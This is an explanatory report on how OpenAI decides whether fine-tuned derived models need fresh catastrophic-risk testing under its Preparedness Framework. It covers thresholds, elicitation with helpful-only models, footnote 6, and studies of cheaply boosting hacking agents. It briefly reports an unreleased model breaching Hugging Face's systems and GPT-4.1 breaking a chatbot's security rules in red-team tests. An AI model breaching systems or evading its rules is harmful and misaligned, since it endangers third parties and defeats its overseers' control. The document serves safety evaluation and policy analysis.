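# When OpenAI re-tests a fine-tuned model for catastrophic risk: deep research, Codex and ChatGPT agent

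## Derived models and OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risk

OpenAI often builds a product by training an existing general model further for one job. Deep research, released in February 2025, searches the web and writes long reports on what it finds. Codex writes and repairs software. ChatGPT agent operates a computer for its user. The specialised model inside such a product is a derived model, and the model it came from is its parent.

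OpenAI also tests its most capable models for catastrophic risk before release. A model might, for example, help someone with little training make a biological weapon, or automate attacks on well-defended computer networks. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, the public safety report on a model, or in an addendum, a shorter report that supplements an earlier card. OpenAI (2025) attached two addenda to the card for o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025. One covers Codex, and the other covers a version of Operator, an agent that works in a web browser.

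For every derived model, OpenAI must therefore choose whether to run the full catastrophic-risk tests again or apply the parent model's classification without repeating them.

### From parent model to product

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trains models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's numerical weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports that models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

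OpenAI can run the same loop to train a model further for one job, starting with the parent's weights and using tasks from that job. For a coding model, the task might be to fix a bug in a software project, and the grader might run the project's own tests. The derived model keeps what the parent learned about subjects such as chemistry and network protocols, so the parent's test results are informative. They may not be enough, because the derived model also picks up new habits, such as persisting through a long series of commands.

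OpenAI turns a derived model into a product by giving it tools, such as a browser or a command line, deciding who may use it and what it may access, and adding safeguards, such as software that monitors for dangerous requests. The company can change any of these without altering the model's weights. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots" to the system card of its GPT-6 Astra model. The appendix describes dots as always-on agents that rely on existing model and agent capabilities, which would make them a new product around an existing model.

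The models that matter here, in order of release:

| Model | Release | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| deep research | February 2025 | an early version of o3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | none (general model) |
| codex-1 | May 2025 | o3 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | o3 (same model family) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none (general model) |
| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | an updated reasoning model, not named |
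| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | no single parent named; successor to GPT-5.2-Codex |

The first row is unusual because deep research reached users two months before o3 did, when there was no published o3 verdict to apply to it.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's policy for these tests is the Preparedness Framework. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each model got one grade before safety measures and another after. OpenAI could release a model only if the second grade was Medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that grade was High or below.

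The differences between the levels are clearest in the weapons category. At Low, a model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. At Medium, it gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. At High, it gave that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Critical included models that could carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI admitted that its estimates of these levels were speculative.

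OpenAI rewrote the policy in April 2025. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in the work, and keeps two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI may release a model with such a capability only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical capability carries a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route to harm, and requires safeguards even during development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

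Under Version 2, OpenAI measures three areas, called Tracked Categories, for each deployment the policy covers: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Version 2 removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics.

In the biological and chemical category, a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them "to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and specialists call the extra help novice uplift. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI measures the help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Strictly, a derived model is therefore judged by all the help it gives beyond that baseline, even if each generation adds only a little to the last.

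OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole attacks, from start to finish, on targets with fairly good defences, or by automating the work of finding flaws that matter in practice and using them to break in. This threshold is different because it doesn't mention novices or a 2021 baseline. Whether a model that only made skilled hackers faster would qualify depends on what counts as a bottleneck.

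A model rates High for self-improvement if it would help OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

The safeguards required for a High rating also differ among the three categories. All three require strong security around the model. For biology, protection against misuse must also be in place before outside release. Cybersecurity has the same requirements, plus protection against the model itself taking harmful actions during large-scale use inside OpenAI.

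In an outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, and criticized the passages on safeguards for not setting a level of assurance. The thresholds were still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model that the company had designated Critical, in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to develop the framework so that it brings safeguards together across training and deployment.

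### How OpenAI reaches a verdict

The process starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The tests are proxies, since a quiz on laboratory troubleshooting is quite different from an actual attack. The framework does not state the threshold scores, so an outsider cannot check a result using the framework alone. To validate the automated tests, OpenAI can order Deep Dives, which may include laboratory studies, assessments by independent organisations, or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

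Testers try to find the most that a model can do, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tests at the most capable settings, with the best available supporting software, and on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, which can mean training a separate "helpful-only" model. The o3 tests show that refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On long-form questions about making biological weapons, the o3 version that OpenAI planned to release refused every question about operational planning, while the helpful-only version scored above 20% at each of the five stages the questions covered. Even with these methods, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

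Web access can instead make a score overstate a model's ability, because the model may find the answer to a test question online rather than work it out. This is called browsing contamination, and it is why OpenAI reported o3's results on hacking challenges without browsing.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it hasn't and recommend nothing further, or ask for a Deep Dive if the evidence is too thin. SAG considers the scores but isn't bound by them, since OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" on everything available, including how sound the tests were. Applying an earlier finding to a derived model therefore means relying on SAG's judgment as well as the scores.

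SAG only advises. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints SAG's members and can decide without them. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@12

Many of the scores depend on how many tries the model gets. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@12 is the chance that at least one of twelve does. If a model solves a hacking challenge one time in ten and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Pass@12 is the more relevant measure of the risk from an attacker who can easily keep trying.

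Two models with the same pass@1 over a set of problems can have very different pass@12. Suppose model A solves each of two challenges 20% of the time, while model B solves the first 40% of the time and never solves the second. Both average 20% at pass@1, but at pass@12 A scores about 93% and B about 50%, because retries don't help with a problem the model can't solve.

OpenAI used pass@12 for o3's capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. It ran the model 16 times on each challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one complete attempt. That phrase is ambiguous. The usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of 12 attempts that contain at least one success. If the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, 75% of the groups would include that success,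 and the challenge would count as 75% solved. If OpenAI instead picked the 12 most successful attempts, the same challenge would count as fully solved.

### The verdict on o3

OpenAI published o3's system card on 16 April 2025, a day after version 2 of the framework. The first models it released under that version were o3 and o4-mini. SAG determined that o3 did not reach High in any of the three Tracked Categories.

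In one biology test, OpenAI gave its models 108 published laboratory protocols with errors planted in them and asked how to fix each one. It compared the results with those of 19 scientists with PhDs. No version of o3 reached the experts' consensus score of 54%, and only the helpful-only version with browsing beat their median of 42%. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people learn only by working in a field, o3 scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but did not beat the experts' consensus (80%). OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It expected its models to reach that point in the near future. Helping experts with a known threat would have been roughly Medium by the wording of the 2023 scale, but version 2 has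 no name for that level.

In cybersecurity, o3 solved 89% of the high-school-level CTF challenges at pass@12, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones. OpenAI judged the professional score insufficient for High. It also asked o3 to break into two emulated computer networks, one modelled on a small online retailer, and reach sensitive data. The model failed in both, even when given a rough plan, and succeeded only when the testers supplied part of the solution code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, concluded from its own tests that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. On self-improvement, OpenAI found that o3 performed better than earlier models on software engineering and AI research tasks and handled clearly specified coding tasks competently, but was still below High.

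o3 was below OpenAI's threshold in every risk category, though only narrowly in biology. A month later OpenAI released codex-1, which it made by training o3 further, and two months after that it released ChatGPT agent. These releases raise the question of when OpenAI may apply a parent model's risk classification to a model derived from it.

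## OpenAI's rule on which new models must be tested

Before OpenAI decides whether to re-test a derived model, it has to decide whether the Preparedness Framework covers that model. A covered model must go through the automated tests, and SAG must review the results. OpenAI has made no such promise for models outside the framework. The rule for deciding which models are covered takes up half a page and a footnote in version 2. It replaced a 2023 text in which OpenAI treated fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of tasks, quite differently.

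### What OpenAI promised in 2023

In the 2023 framework, fine-tuning was mainly a method of testing. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a model would be in the "worst known case", and it reasoned that a model trained for one kind of misuse might show more ability than a general one. It therefore promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safety measures in place, as well as base models with carefully written prompts. For cybersecurity, this would mean training the model to hack better and then testing its hacking ability.

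OpenAI planned to use these versions only for testing, and it made no separate promise about models that it fine-tuned to sell. But it did promise to repeat its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The doubling trigger would probably miss most derived models. If the parent took 100 units of effective compute and a round of coding practice adds five, the total rises by 5%, far less than the required increase of more than 100%. The phrase about non-trivial changes is much broader. Taken literally, it required new tests for any derived model that had become noticeably better at something dangerous.

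It is doubtful that OpenAI kept its promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for specific tasks. The LessWrong essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* says OpenAI is the only company to have made this commitment, but finds limited evidence that it followed through. AI Lab Watch says OpenAI ignored the part about fine-tuning. OpenAI did train helpful-only models for its tests, but training a model to stop refusing is different from training it to be good at making weapons.

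A reply in the discussion of the LessWrong essay argues that companies sometimes already have a specialised version of a model in-house, which can reasonably be expected to outperform the general one in its field, yet they don't seem to test it. A coding model made from o3 is close to what a tester would build if asked for a version of o3 that specialises in software. OpenAI would therefore also have learned something about how far an attacker could push o3 itself by testing the coding model.

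### The "plausible chance" test

Under section 3.2 of version 2, the framework covers every new or changed deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses that threshold's risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a product could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains.

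OpenAI gives no figure for a plausible chance, so except in clear cases it has to use its judgment before running the tests that would inform it. For a derived model, the best evidence available is usually the parent's results. By the time it released o3, OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of High in biology, so even a modest gain might plausibly have been enough for a model made from o3 to reach High. o3 was further from High in cybersecurity, so the same derived model can have a plausible chance of reaching High in one category and hardly any in another. A plausible chance in one category is enough to bring the model under the framework, and OpenAI runs its suite of automated tests on every covered model.

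The condition about Safeguards Reports only matters when OpenAI has already written one, normally because an earlier model reached High. Suppose the parent model is High in biology and OpenAI has released it with suitable protections. A derived model of about the same ability could also reach High in biology, but if the existing report already addresses that risk, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to test the derived model. It would still require testing if the derived model could plausibly reach Critical in biology or High in cybersecurity.

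### Four examples of what the framework covers

One of OpenAI's four examples of covered deployments is every frontier model it plans to release outside the company. OpenAI names o1 and o3 as instances but doesn't define "frontier", and it is unclear whether a specialised model made from a frontier model also counts as one.

Another example is any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". An agentic system carries out a series of actions by itself, such as searching the web or running commands. This example includes important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It suits derived models well because an agent's tools and training for long tasks can advance the capability frontier even if the agent knows no more than its parent model. AI Lab Watch criticized much of version 2 but welcomed the breadth of both examples.

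The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they mean the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. The rule can apply even without further training by OpenAI, so a model that was safe enough as a chatbot may need another assessment once it can operate a computer.

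Releasing weights is the most drastic of these changes, because anyone can then train the model further and OpenAI can't take it back. For gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI studied whether a malicious actor could fine-tune it to reach High. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and results and sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and SAG. OpenAI had limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. The fine-tuning study was much like the testing that OpenAI had promised in 2023 for its models in general, but in version 2 OpenAI mentions fine-tuning for testing only in connection with models whose weights it will release.

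Most derived models would come under the last example, incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller one that learns from the outputs of a larger one. The word "unexpectedly" is odd, because a coding model that OpenAI had expected to be far more capable than its parent would not fit the example as written. The plausible-chance test would still cover that model if it came near a threshold, so this may just be loose drafting. But it suggests that whoever wrote it thought of updates as routine and large gains as surprises.

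When it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, SAG makes the final decision. OpenAI doesn't explain how such cases reach SAG, and SAG may never consider a model if the team behind the product sees no ambiguity. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and SAG's recommendations, and can report a suspected breach of the policy. Outsiders get less information, because OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" and can say nothing when it decides that a model is out of scope.

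### Footnote 6

The framework's most important sentence for derived models is probably in a footnote to the example about incremental updates. OpenAI writes there that a model it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one it has already found to be below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is "reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". (To quantise a model is to store its weights less precisely, so that it needs fewer computing resources to run.)

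OpenAI doesn't give its reasons, but they are easy to guess. It often releases new versions, and many change little besides tone, speed or price. If the parent model was far below every threshold and the extra training was slight, the full tests would almost certainly give the same result, and running them would take time that testers could have spent on a model close to a threshold.

This default works well for distilled and quantised models, which are usually cheaper copies and seldom more capable than the original. It's strange to apply it to models fine-tuned for a job as well, because that training is meant to make the model better at something, sometimes a skill close to a Tracked Category, as software engineering is to hacking.

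It's also unclear what "safety measures" means. If OpenAI means only safeguards, such as monitoring or access restrictions, the footnote adds little, since a model below High doesn't need High safeguards anyway. If it means tests as well, the footnote is an exemption from testing. The footnote appears in the section on testing scope, which favours the second reading, and OpenAI used much the same reasoning a month later when it released codex-1 based on o3's results.

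The larger problem is that the exception depends on how much the model has gained, not on how close its parent was to the threshold. Suppose High begins at 100 on some scale. A model derived from a parent at 60 could gain 20 points, a large increase, and still be well below High. If the parent is at 97, a gain of three points is enough to reach High, and few people would call that a significant increase. The plausible-chance test handles this case correctly, because a model that starts at 97 plainly has a plausible chance of reaching 100. The footnote can therefore conflict with the clause it is attached to when the parent is close to the threshold, and those parents ought to cause the most concern.

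Small gains can also add up. If five successive models are each 4% more capable than the one before, the fifth is about 22% more capable than the model they started from. Whether the footnote allows this depends on whether OpenAI must have tested an earlier model to count it as below High. If so, each new model is compared with one that was actually tested. Otherwise, OpenAI could rely on one old set of tests for a whole family of models.

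OpenAI also left out parents that are already High. The scope clause suggests that OpenAI treats models derived from them as High too and reuses its existing protections. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards for this reason. Assuming that a model is High because its parent was is much safer than assuming it is below High for the same reason, since the most likely mistake is to protect a model that didn't need it. But the derived model might have reached Critical, or the parent's safeguards might not suit the new product. For example, a filter designed to catch dangerous questions in a chat may miss a dangerous series of computer commands.

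The footnote applies to a parent that did not cross "a High capability threshold". OpenAI doesn't say how it applies to a parent that is High in one category but not in another. The sensible reading is that each category is treated separately, so a parent's High rating in biology doesn't affect how OpenAI treats its descendants in cybersecurity.

### How would OpenAI notice a rise in capability?

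Under footnote 6, a model needs no further measures unless someone has reason to think it has become significantly more capable. The footnote appears to excuse the model from the tests that would be the obvious way to find out.

This isn't quite as circular as it sounds, because OpenAI can use easily available evidence to decide whether a model needs the full tests. It knows how much further training the model has had and what the training was for. It can also look at ordinary benchmarks, which developers run anyway, and its staff use new models before the public does. But this evidence helps only if it tracks the capability in question. A coding benchmark gives some idea of whether a model has become better at hacking, but almost none of whether it could help a novice grow a pathogen. OpenAI doesn't list in the framework which evidence it looks at, or how large a change would be a reason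 for concern.

There is also a case for running the automated tests on every new model. OpenAI says in version 2 that it built the automated suite because it was releasing models more often and wanted evaluations that scale. If the tests can keep up with frequent releases, the exemption saves less work than it seems to. They still take some effort, since good elicitation may require a separate helpful-only version of each derived model. But even a rough run on the release version would be more informative than a guess.

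### Steven Adler's objection

Version 2 came out on 15 April 2025, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, quickly objected. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X. Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote the post in their Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, and say he was complaining that the framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models.

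That summary conflates two kinds of fine-tuned model. In 2023 OpenAI explicitly promised to test versions trained for misuse, and version 2 keeps that only as an example of what to do when the weights will be public. Footnote 6 is about fine-tuned products, which OpenAI had not explicitly promised to test, though its general promise to test after any non-trivial change covered them. Both changes reduce testing, but the two texts support Adler most strongly on the versions trained for misuse.

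He is also right that OpenAI dropped the commitment quietly. Version 2 has a change log of 12 items, and this change isn't among them. In the item on elicitation, OpenAI calls the new approach more detailed and mentions a range of techniques, but doesn't say that it removed a particular one. OpenAI says the log lists only key changes, but the list includes its decision to give safety drills less priority, so OpenAI was willing to record a weaker commitment when it thought of one.

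Adler told his followers that he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and that OpenAI hadn't strictly been obliged to do the work. In another post, included in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he granted that people can disagree about whether testing fine-tuned models is necessary. He also thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off. That is a modest request, and it's hard to see a good reason to refuse it. Neither article contains a reply from OpenAI to him.

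### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as version 2. It advertised the model as better at coding and following instructions, and published no system card for it. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI did not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

That means one of the four examples doesn't apply to GPT-4.1, but the framework may still cover it, because the examples only illustrate the plausible-chance test. OpenAI needed to argue that GPT-4.1 had no plausible chance of reaching High, and it probably could have. It released o3 that same week and found it below High in every category, so if GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in biology and hacking, a full set of tests would have changed nothing. The missing system card doesn't prove that OpenAI ran no tests, but it does mean that OpenAI gave the public a label for the model without making that argument.

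When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policies, a spokesperson pointed to the scope clause and to a 2023 blog post. In the post, OpenAI had said it would give priority in safety testing only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This standard differs from the scope clause and is much worse for derived models. A specialised model might be mediocre at most things but exceptionally good at breaking into computers. It would not be more powerful overall than the industry frontier, but it could well have a plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity.

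Outsiders found that GPT-4.1 behaved differently from GPT-4o, the model it was meant to succeed. SplxAI, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that OpenAI's distinction made little sense to him when the company was promoting GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor. These results aren't evidence about catastrophic risk, since ignoring instructions doesn't make a chatbot more capable in areas such as biology. But they are a reason not to assume that a new model resembles an old one in ways nobody has checked.

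Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing safety evaluations of powerful recent models.

### New laws and new policies in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy alongside the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the scope clause and footnote 6 stayed in place.

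The two policies don't cover the same models, and a derived model could easily fall under one and not the other. Whether the newer policy applies depends on legal definitions that involve the amount of computing power used in training, which is not a factor in section 3.2. The newer policy's threshold for harm is also lower, at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in the Preparedness Framework.

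OpenAI must keep a report on the risks of each model subject to the EU act. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting those risks. The leading example is when a model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training". Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on a vast body of text, including the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses to make derived models. New integrations that materially raise the risk can also require an update, as can a serious incident.

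Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. For California, OpenAI documents its assessments in the same kind of report, called a transparency report. It applies the update rules only to models under the EU act, and describes no separate test for modified models under the California act.

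The same policy partly explains how OpenAI would notice a rise in capability. OpenAI can run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, or when it has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. Version 2 had no option between the full automated suite and no tests at all. A quick check on every derived model would fill that gap, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run one.

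In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there were early signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting the framework, which mostly dates back to 2023, because models are now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

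Some of the rules that OpenAI adopted that month depend on how capable a model is, regardless of which model it was derived from. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. Counting as an incremental update doesn't exempt a derived model from this monitoring, but monitoring for bad behaviour doesn't replace measuring what a model can do.

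OpenAI's September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, goes further, arguing that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If that includes runs that produce specialised models, OpenAI would have to make its safety case before such a model was finished. The company was still working on a framework to codify the idea.

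OpenAI's most recent statement is *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. It divides the safeguards by stage: sandboxes to contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use them, and protection against misuse and misalignment on release. But as far as OpenAI's public documents show, it has not yet replaced section 3.2, and footnote 6 still sets the default for a model fine-tuned from a parent below High. Fewer of OpenAI's leading models now fit that description. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, so the footnote won't cover the cybersecurity risk of any model OpenAI makes from it.

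## How further training and new tools can change a model's risk

An assessor has to work out what has changed since OpenAI reached a verdict before applying it to a new product. A verdict can have two parts. The capability finding covers what the model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. The safeguards finding, which OpenAI needs only once a model is rated High, covers whether a particular product's protections reduce the risk enough. Four things can change between a parent model and a product made from it: the weights, the tools, the access people have, and the safeguards. All four appear in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI doesn't list them together.

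### Weights, tools, access and safeguards

Further training changes a model's weights, so any of the parent model's capability scores may be out of date. It can also weaken the safeguards, because models learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, and more training can undo this. If the parent was rated High and OpenAI relied on its refusals, someone has to check that the derived model still refuses.

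Adding a tool doesn't change a model's weights, but it can still invalidate the earlier finding about what the model can do. A browser gives the model facts it didn't learn in training. A terminal lets it run commands and see the results, so it can try out an attack instead of only describing one. The effect of a new tool depends largely on whether testers gave the parent model an equivalent one. If they tested the parent with a good browser, adding a browser to the product shouldn't change much.

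Tools can also undermine the safeguards finding. One argument OpenAI suggests for the safety of a misaligned model is that the system around it gives it no way to do harm. That argument is much weaker once a product has connectors, which link the model to its user's email, files and other accounts.

Access means who can use the product, and how. OpenAI matches its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, so a capability finding for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers doesn't apply to one that anybody can download and retrain. Smaller changes in access mostly affect the safeguards finding. If OpenAI had judged a High-capability model safe because only vetted biologists could use it, it would need a new argument before opening the model to everyone.

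Changing the safeguards doesn't change what a model can do. If the parent model was below High, OpenAI's verdict on its risk didn't depend on safeguards, so it can also apply to a product with weak filters. If the parent model was High, OpenAI has to review its finding about the safeguards, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

The same safeguard may also work less well in a new setting. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) points out that the vast majority of published safety evaluations test a model without the software that turns it into an agent. One model in the paper scored 90% on a test of social bias, and 99% on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. Social bias is a very different risk from biological weapons, but if removing the answer options can change a safety score by nine points, a refusal rate measured in a chat window may not hold for an agent.

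### The margin condition

For a parent below High, whether OpenAI can safely keep the capability finding comes down to a sum:

*parent's measured level + largest plausible gain < threshold*

OpenAI publishes no formula like this, but it is a natural way to make the "plausible chance" test precise. On the same invented scale as before, High begins at 100. If a round of training plus a new tool could add at most 15 points, a parent model at 55 would give a model at 70 or below, so OpenAI can keep the parent's verdict. A parent at 90 could give a model at 105, so OpenAI has to test the new model. That model might be at only 93, but nobody can know this in advance, so the condition uses the largest plausible gain rather than the most likely one.

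The assessor has to do the calculation separately for each Tracked Category. Real test results are also harder to interpret than points on a single scale, because a model that already scores 95% on a quiz can't gain another 15 points, however much it has improved.

The parent's measured level is a lower bound, so the assessor should also add an allowance for any ability the testers failed to bring out. If the parent scores 75 and training adds 15 points, the derived model reaches 90 and passes. But if better software and longer runs could have raised the parent's score by another 12 points, the total is 102 and the derived model fails. The two allowances overlap a little, because some of the apparent gain from training comes from the model learning to use an ability its parent already had. Adding both in full therefore errs on the side of testing.

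In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it includes "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, though it gives no figures. It also says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold. If the record for a parent model listed terminal access as one of those conditions, anyone assessing a model derived from it would know to look at that first.

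### Longer runs, better software and cheap training

How much a test understates a model's abilities depends partly on how long the testers let it work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models different budgets of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by how long the work would take a skilled person.

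*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten models' results on 71 CTF hacking challenges. Every model, including o3 and three Codex models, was still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Outside hacking, a much larger budget than usual added about 12 points on expert-level mathematics but only 0.3 points on medical questions. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. If so, assessors should make a larger allowance for missed ability in cybersecurity than on written biology questions.

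Newer models also gained more from a large budget than older ones did. A short test could therefore show little difference between a parent model and a derived model, even when a longer test would show a large difference.

Users can also improve an agent cheaply. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open coding model that solved 58% of a set of high-school-level CTF challenges on its first attempt. They then spent eight GPU-hours, costing less than $36, improving it without help from people or stronger models. The success rate rose by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, which changes neither the weights nor the tools. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement because the starting score allowed one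 attempt and the best later ones allowed several, so an attacker who gets only one try at a live system would gain less.

The same team trained the model further on just 33 of its own successful runs. After going through them five times, the model consistently beat the original on new challenges. After ten times, it did better on single attempts at the practice challenges, but its answers became less varied and its scores over many attempts fell. A derived model could look better than its parent at pass@1 and worse at pass@12, so an assessor needs to measure both.

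A model can also seem less capable than it is because it lacks tools or uses them badly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites studies in which adding missing tools frequently improved performance by over 10%, and others in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. Training a model to use its tools properly could turn some of those failures into successes, even if the model learned nothing new about biology or hacking.

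### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI's most direct evidence on how much training can add to a model's capabilities comes from gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights that it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then measured how capable it had become. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further.

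OpenAI's reason for leaving out self-improvement matches the margin condition: the model was not close to High in that category, and a little more training was unlikely to take it much further.

The OpenAI team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. This left its general abilities intact. They then used reinforcement learning to make two versions of the model. The biology version practised answering questions with a web browser, and its training reused browsing data from deep research. The hacking version practised on 264 CTF challenges with a terminal and a browser. The team held back the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

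OpenAI compared the results with those of o3 and three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. o3 served as a proxy for the High threshold. SAG had already found o3 below High, so a model that did no better was probably below High too.

In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge questions and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. Even after extra training in finding errors in laboratory protocols, it fell short of human experts at that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further automated tests with OpenAI. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

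Hacking practice barely improved the model. Its score on professional CTF challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a score three points below o3's. Without hints, no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of training and software, none of which added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

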